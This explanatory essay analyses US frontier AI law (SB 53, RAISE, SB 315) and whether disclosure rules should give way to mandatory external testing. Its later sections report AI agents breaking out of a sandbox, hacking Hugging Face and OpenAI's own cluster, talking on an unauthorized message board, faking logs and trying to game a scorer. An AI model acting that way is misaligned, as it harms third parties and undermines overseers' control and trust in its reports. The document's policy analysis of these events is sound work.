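# Should frontier AI move from transparency rules to binding regulation with mandatory external testing?

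## What separates a transparency rule from binding regulation?

Frontier AI regulation is the law that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. In the United States, it consists mainly of three state laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted between September 2025 and July 2026. All three require the largest developers to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. None sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release. Since mid-2026, a growing number of lawmakers, campaigners and AI companies have asked for more, above all mandatory external testing and a public authority with the power to stop a dangerous model.

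### Models, compute, evaluations and audits

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts the weights by running large amounts of data through the model. Compute is the arithmetic that training requires, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. After the first long training run, developers usually refine the model in shorter runs, called fine-tuning.

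Lawmakers use the term "frontier model" for the few general-purpose models capable of exceptional harm, such as killing many people or causing a billion dollars in damage, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Nobody can measure that danger directly, so legislators have used training compute as a proxy. The three state laws all set the threshold at 10^26 operations and count fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many. The threshold is crude, and the Center for Data Innovation points out that setting it too broadly would subject relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation, while setting it too narrowly would miss some dangerous ones.

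An evaluation tests the model. Testers might ask it for help with a weapon, or let it operate on a simulated computer network, and record what happens. An audit checks the company against a stated standard, such as a statute or the company's own published policy, and can be done without querying the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups both under "third-party assessment". Outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff, and they bring other expertise. The explainer also warns that it remains notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

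### From promise to license

The weakest way for a government to influence what a developer does with a risky model is to accept a voluntary commitment. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework explaining how the company assesses and limits severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places the Seoul commitments among those with the lightest touch. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may be embarrassed, but the commitment itself carries no penalty.

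A transparency rule, or duty to disclose, goes one step further by requiring the developer to publish its safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments, and to report serious incidents to the government. If the developer fails to do so or misleads the public, the state can take it to court.

Mandatory external assessment adds a review by someone independent of the company. The findings can differ greatly depending on whether the legislature requires an audit of the company's conduct or an evaluation of its model. A developer that refuses the assessor access breaks the law, but one that cooperates and receives a bad report may still be free to release the model unless the legislature has attached a consequence to the report.

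Under government safety standards, a public body decides how safe a model must be. A developer that releases a model below the standard is in breach even if it has hidden nothing. New York came close to this in 2025, when its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described that version as a bill that would bar model releases posing certain risks, but the amended law contains no such bar.

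The strongest arrangement is licensing, which requires a developer to get the regulator's approval before releasing a model. Releasing a model without permission is an offense, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A safety standard instead lets the developer make the first judgment, and the regulator steps in afterwards. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, spoke of releasing certain models only once they had been "proven safe", but the executive order that followed in June made government access before release voluntary.

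In this debate, "binding regulation" usually means enforceable duties beyond disclosure, including mandatory external testing, specified safety standards and approval before release. The term can be misleading because transparency laws are also binding.

### What a transparency law leaves open

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, shows how a disclosure law can bind companies. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that departs from its own framework, even if it published every document on time. Voluntary promises therefore become enforceable once the company writes them down. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts this as a strength. In the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three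 state laws, he argues that lawmakers are right to begin with mandatory disclosure because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology.

The law does not specify how safe a model must be. The developer must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a capability counts as potentially catastrophic, but it chooses those thresholds itself. It must also describe how it applies safeguards, but no provision specifies how well they must work. It may even loosen its framework, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Two companies could therefore get the same alarming test result, make opposite decisions about release, and both obey the law. Legislators in California and New York acknowledged this in the findings that open both statutes, where they wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

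*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a design that trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The statute gives the state little power to do that verification. California's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, and the attorney general can sue, but no section gives a state body the right to test a model or send in an inspector. The report's recommendations include strengthening California's "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

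### What the three state laws require

The statutes share most of their wording. Each applies to a "frontier developer", a person or company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Each places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York defined the large developer by compute until it amended its law to use the revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

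The shared target is catastrophic risk. In all three states this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
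- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. A risk also does not count if it comes from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
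|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
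| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |

California's law is the only one of the three already in effect. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* calls it the first AI safety law in the nation. The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

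A large developer must publish two main documents, a framework and a transparency report. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased model weights, incident response, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The transparency report is due by the release of each new or substantially modified model, and must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A system card, which companies already tend to issue with a new model, counts as a transparency report if it contains the same information. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or security, but must describe and justify what they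 remove.

Large developers also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds and will often exclude near misses. Theft or alteration of model weights, or a loss of control, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The term also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, late amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

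The same amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to Morrison Foerster, New York then amended its law to make the same tenfold cut, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and each later one, previously up to $30 million, at most $3 million. For any company large enough to face it, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. That is unlikely to decide whether a company releases a model, though a lawsuit by a state attorney general may hurt the company in other ways.

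The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that replaced the original RAISE Act, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will receive the reports and can write rules to implement the law, including further reporting and publication duties. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and unlike a licensing authority, the office does not judge the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

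Illinois copied the disclosure statement and the penalties, but the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. This requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. No other US jurisdiction requires this, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). California and New York only require a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so it could lawfully report that they were not involved at all. According to CSIS, both states considered a third-party requirement. California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text, and New York dropped a similar one from RAISE after fierce opposition.

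Under the Illinois rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety, and must see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

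The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is partly right, but the auditor verifies the company's compliance, and the statute nowhere requires the auditor to test a model. The law is therefore narrower than CSIS suggests by listing Illinois among the states that make third-party evaluation a hard obligation. It may still have effects well beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since the developers they cover will operate both in those states and nationwide.

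### Example: one test result under different rules

*Northmere, an imaginary developer, has annual revenue of $2 billion and a new model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Three weeks before the launch, its own testers find that the model can give a person with little training expert-level help toward a biological weapon. The filter that should block such requests stops nine out of ten.*

If Northmere has only made a voluntary commitment, its executives can delay the launch, improve the filter, or launch anyway and keep the test result to themselves. Outsiders may never learn that the test took place.

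Under SB 53, whether Northmere may launch depends first on its own framework. If the company has written that it will not release a model with this capability until its filter stops 99 percent of requests, launching now would breach the framework and expose the company to a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework instead leaves senior management to weigh the risks against the benefits and decide, Northmere may launch as long as it publishes a truthful summary of the assessment and its results by the day of release. The test result is not a critical safety incident, since nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer, so Northmere does not have to report it to any state office beforehand. The company could also rewrite a strict framework into a lenient one and publish its reasons within 30 days.

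From 2028 the Illinois auditor would examine Northmere as well, though perhaps not until months after the launch. The auditor would compare the company's records with its framework and report any material deviation. If the framework was lenient and Northmere followed it, the auditor could find nothing to report. Under a law that required external testing before release, outside testers would attack the filter themselves and might find that it fails far more often than one time in ten. Northmere could still launch after a bad result if the law required only the test.

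A government safety standard would remove that choice. If it required a filter that stops 99 percent of such requests, Northmere would have to fix the filter or hold the model back, whatever its own framework allowed. But its executives would still judge first whether the filter met the standard, and they might persuade themselves that the test had exaggerated the danger. The regulator might find out only after the release.

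If the law requires approval before release, Northmere submits the test result to the authority and cannot launch in three weeks, or at all, until the authority is satisfied. It must wait even if the testers were mistaken and the model was never dangerous.

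## Why did lawmakers begin with transparency, and what has it delivered?

Lawmakers began with transparency because they knew too little to set safety standards for frontier models. The companies had most of the expertise and nearly all of the test results. The worst harms that researchers predicted had not happened, so nobody could be sure which would come first, or how. A legislature that wrote a particular test into law might have found the test useless a year later.

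The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem with new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but few people can foresee the harm it will do at that stage. By the time the harm is clear, whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

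In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Acting early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. A disclosure duty is supposed to ease the dilemma because it doesn't commit the state to a particular test, and the information it brings in can guide the next law. But this works only if warning signs appear early enough for a legislature to act, and if companies notice and report them.

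### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried to go beyond transparency. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required frontier developers to maintain a kill switch, undergo a yearly outside audit, and determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical".

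Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". That objection does not explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, since it also covers only the largest models. The main difference is that SB 53 requires neither a kill switch nor an audit.

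In between, a group of AI scholars worked out an alternative at Newsom's request, publishing *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development, according to Swift (2025), in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*. They mainly advised making companies disclose more to the public, but they also saw a need for independent assessment of the harm models could do. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel notes that they suggested a public registry of AI incidents, similar to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

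Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines in July 2025, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Outside assessment stayed optional, and incident reports go to a state office instead of a public registry.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, backed this approach in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It argued that agreeing on safety standards and evaluation methods could take months to years, while the methods go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive". Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and a system card and certify that they comply with the framework. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. The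 disclosures would help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted, and companies could no longer withdraw them as models became more powerful.

The proposal also suited Anthropic. In its response to a draft of the California report, Anthropic wrote that it already followed many of the recommendations, so a law based on them would have required few changes from it while making less open rivals follow them too. The same response said that powerful AI could arrive by the end of 2026, which would have left less than two years for the evidence to accumulate.

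### What the companies have published

SB 53 lets the state hold a developer to its own safety framework, so the law's effect depends largely on what the frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve that companies had published since the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

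Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many promises used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which left the company free to decide later.

These scores are strict for a young industry, and a company may do more in practice than it has written down. Still, a company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54 percent, so the typical developer could have tripled its score by making commitments that competitors had already made.

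The study, which appeared shortly before SB 53 took effect, describes the frameworks at one moment. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how they change by collecting 43 versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks and tracing 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For eight of the revisions, the company had published some account of what it had changed. Those accounts omitted 30 percent of the 392 material changes. The share rises to 64 percent when it includes changes the accounts mentioned only vaguely, by indicating that something in the general area had changed.

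Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so these weakenings made up a little under half of all material changes. On the strict count, the published accounts omitted 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. For instance, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerates research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. A later version dropped the figure, while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" the capability levels.

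SB 53 has not visibly changed this. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before 2026 and 67 percent for the five since, although Zhu warns that so few cases cannot show what the law caused. The study is also limited because Zhu used language models for both the first coding and the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They disagreed much less about whether it had mentioned the change at all, so the 30 percent figure is more reliable.

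Other reviews have reached similar conclusions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED. Zhu also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which shows that developers initially became more transparent but then became less so.

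### The attack that nobody had to report

The duty to report incidents had its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models were running as agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) in a sandbox (an isolated environment without internet access). They found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to OpenAI's test. Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its own role on July 21.

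It disclosed this voluntarily. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed cases in which their own models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. SB 53 did not require them to report those cases either.

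Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the legal test to the attack. Since nobody was hurt, only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply. They thought the deception arguable, because it was not yet clear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also thought it arguable that the attack fell outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The test measured hacking skill in a closed environment, and OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. On this point, their reading fits the statute better than KQED's claim that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. They thought the hardest thing to show was that the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

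The evidence of deception has since become stronger. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the nonprofit evaluator METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the link to a catastrophe on the scale the statute describes remains as debatable as before. Arnold and Llerena object to the rule's structure. A report is meant to start an investigation, but a company often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or signals a greater danger until someone has investigated it.

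OpenAI limited what the voluntary account could cover. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though he sponsored the bill. His claim is plausible as far as reporting goes, but nobody can know whether a yearly audit would have found the flaw in the sandbox.

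The number of incidents companies have reported under SB 53 is not yet public. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, according to California's list of required agency reports.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". No penalty under the law was publicly known by early December.

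California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but under older laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. For now it is an ordinary consumer protection and nuisance suit, though the state could still try to use a breach of SB 53 as one of its grounds, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices.

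California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

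Bonta also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. If those policies are part of its published framework, the state could pursue the alleged breaches under SB 53 as well, which carries a far higher maximum penalty. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, although the total depends on how many violations the court counts. Suing under the older laws lets the state avoid the unsettled questions of whether the attack was a critical safety incident and what counts as breaching a framework. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. If he wins, a judge will have imposed safety duties that the legislature left out of SB 53.

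### The case for giving transparency more time

One argument for patience is that these rules are new. Only one of the three state laws is in force, and it is eleven months old. Its first official incident figures are due in January, and the first Illinois audits cannot begin before 2028. Singer and colleagues argue that California's experience can provide real-world evidence to inform a federal law, and that early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks must be, will shape how the state manages these risks for years. Replacing the approach now would discard much of that experience before anyone had studied it.

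Supporters also argue that disclosure is already producing evidence. This is true of the published frameworks, since neither Stelling and colleagues nor Zhu could have done their research without them. But companies had begun publishing frameworks before the law required it. SB 53 also played little visible part in informing the public about the events of the summer. Most of what the public knows about them came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary reports, METR and the attorney general's investigation.

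The more persuasive argument is that the legislature can fix the law while keeping its basic design. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Arnold and Llerena would go further, requiring reports of loss of control and stolen models even if nobody is hurt, and of any event that reveals unexpected capabilities or a security failure. They would also let agencies investigate and adjust the reporting rules as the technology changes. To limit the burden, a company could file a short notice first and the details later.

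California has also begun to add verification. Newsom has signed Senate Bill 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private evaluators supervised by the government. He has also signed Assembly Bill 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. In a September order, he told state agencies to speed up work on both and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, his administration recommended mandatory safety standards and a power to shut models down, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

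Singer and colleagues argue for building on SB 53 rather than treating disclosure as sufficient. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want better reporting of serious incidents, stronger outside assessment and a way to deal with AI systems that take over AI research. Some of those involved now have a professional stake in the outcome: one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor works at the Office of Emergency Services.

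### Which failures could enforcement fix?

Some of the disappointing record is due to a lack of enforcement. The attorney general can already sue a developer that breaks a clear promise in its framework, and a few successful cases would show other companies that they must keep their promises. Without such cases, ignoring the law may be cheaper than obeying it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that, under laws requiring companies to disclose their training data, a developer may rationally prefer a small penalty for silence to the copyright or privacy claims that an honest disclosure could invite. A frontier developer faces a similar choice if a candid report would expose it to a lawsuit.

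If the statute contained no duty to report the Hugging Face attack, the failure was in its drafting, not its enforcement, and an amendment could correct it. An amendment could also address unannounced changes to frameworks. SB 53 requires a company to explain why it made a material change, but a general explanation may satisfy the law without mentioning each change. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, though not of its largest one.

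Vague promises are harder to enforce, because a court cannot easily find that a company broke a commitment to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Stricter enforcement might make the frameworks vaguer, because a company that promises a specific safeguard takes on a legal risk that a less precise competitor avoids. The state could demand more detail, but prescribing what a company must promise is close to setting a safety standard.

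Disclosure is also inherently limited because a developer can report only what it has noticed. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI itself said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A reporting deadline of 15 days, or even one hour, would have made no difference until then.

An honest disclosure may also change nothing. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and the monitoring less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. A law that requires only disclosure gave the state no say in the decision to release.

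## Why do former supporters of transparency say it is no longer enough?

Anthropic supported all three state transparency laws. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lawmakers should now require external testing and give the government power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's companion statement of the same title says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In September, 20 organizations, including SB 53 co-sponsors Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, asked the Senate for binding federal standards.

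### Amodei's argument

Amodei does not regret having backed transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could not see exactly what form the danger would take, and a stricter law written then might well have missed the worst risks. His case for going further now runs as follows:

1. The risks are now definite. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits flaws in software. He believes biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind.
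2. Outsiders can test for these risks. A qualified third party could assess a model in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated R&D that could accelerate the other three.
3. Policy moves more slowly than capability. Congress can take several years to act, while another year or two of progress at the current rate would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".
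4. Disclosure must therefore give way to tests with consequences. A government that waits for still more evidence will act too late.

When Amodei wrote, the first premise was well supported only for cybersecurity, and his claims about biology and loss of control were forecasts. The events of July have since provided evidence on loss of control. On biology, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions a synthetic virus that Stanford researchers created using AI. That shows what trained scientists can do, but the fear is mostly about people without that training.

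Amodei gives the second premise the least support. He says who should do the testing and what it should cover, but not why anyone should expect the results to be reliable.

The third premise also counts against binding regulation, because a legislature that needs years to pass a law may also need years to fix a bad one. Amodei concedes much of this in a footnote about Anthropic's own voluntary safety framework. He writes that when a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A statute is much harder to change than a company's framework. His proposal partly avoids the problem, since a government agency or a supervised private evaluator could update the tests without a new statute.

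The conclusion also depends on the tests having consequences. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, and a duty to fix the problems testers find.

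The argument does not yet show that companies mishandle these dangers, even if the dangers are real and testable. If every developer held back every model that failed its own tests, disclosure might be enough. Amodei writes elsewhere in the essay that he worries society cannot safely entrust AI entirely to companies or to governments, but he names no company that released a model it should have held back. The coalition that wrote to the Senate makes the claim that companies mishandle these dangers central to its case.

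### The coalition's letter

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed the letter, which is dated September 16 and addressed to the Senate's majority and minority leaders. Other signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Five individuals also signed, including Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

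Former supporters of transparency mainly argue that technology companies cannot be allowed to set the safety rules for their own products. As evidence they cite the summer's incidents, accounts from whistleblowers, products that endangered users, and a lack of candor about models that escaped control before release. They want the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory safety standards. They also want compulsory independent evaluations before a company deploys a model, even internally, and a federal law that lets states add stricter rules.

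In November, California's lawsuit against OpenAI lent support to the charge of secrecy. But secrecy is also a reason to write a better transparency law. The conflict of interest is a stronger argument for binding standards. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company that profits from releasing it, and that remains true even when the company reports everything honestly.

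The letter exaggerates in saying that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do. Three weeks earlier, outside investigators working with OpenAI's cooperation had published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it had found was 27 years old, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The researchers also had models try to turn flaws in Firefox into working attacks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

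Anthropic's model gained this ability through general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not through training specifically for it, so another developer could produce a similar model without meaning to build a hacking tool. The model also helped non-experts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning.

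These are a company's claims about its own product, but outsiders have checked many of the findings. According to Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), by November 2 external security firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models and confirmed 94 percent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, nearly two-thirds of them without outside review. As far as it knew, maintainers had fixed 629. Finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them, which helps attackers until the flaws are fixed.

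SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* gives reasons for caution about the model's abilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in its Firefox browser, but its official advisory credited Claude with only three publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Many of the others were probably minor. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all of them. That makes the model's abilities less unusual, but elite researchers are scarce, and Anthropic searched OpenBSD with the model a thousand times for less than $20,000.

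Mythos Preview is good evidence that AI can be dangerous, but it does not show that transparency failed, because none of the proposed rules would have changed much about how Anthropic handled the model. The company published its findings voluntarily. A regulator would have had no general release to block, since Anthropic first gave the model to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so that they could repair important systems before others had similar tools.

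OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety framework. Given the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them on its own. OpenAI significantly strengthened its safeguards before the release and judged for itself whether they were good enough. Under mandatory external testing, an outside tester would have made that judgment, and a power to block releases could have delayed this one if the safeguards were found inadequate.

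### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face is the clearest evidence that a developer can lose control of its own models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

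Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as early accounts suggested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive. The attack was futile either way, because many agents already had the answer they needed and wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Some recognized that attacking another company was outside their task but still joined in.

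According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They then attacked OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

METR's account has limits. The investigators used often unreliable AI agents to help analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

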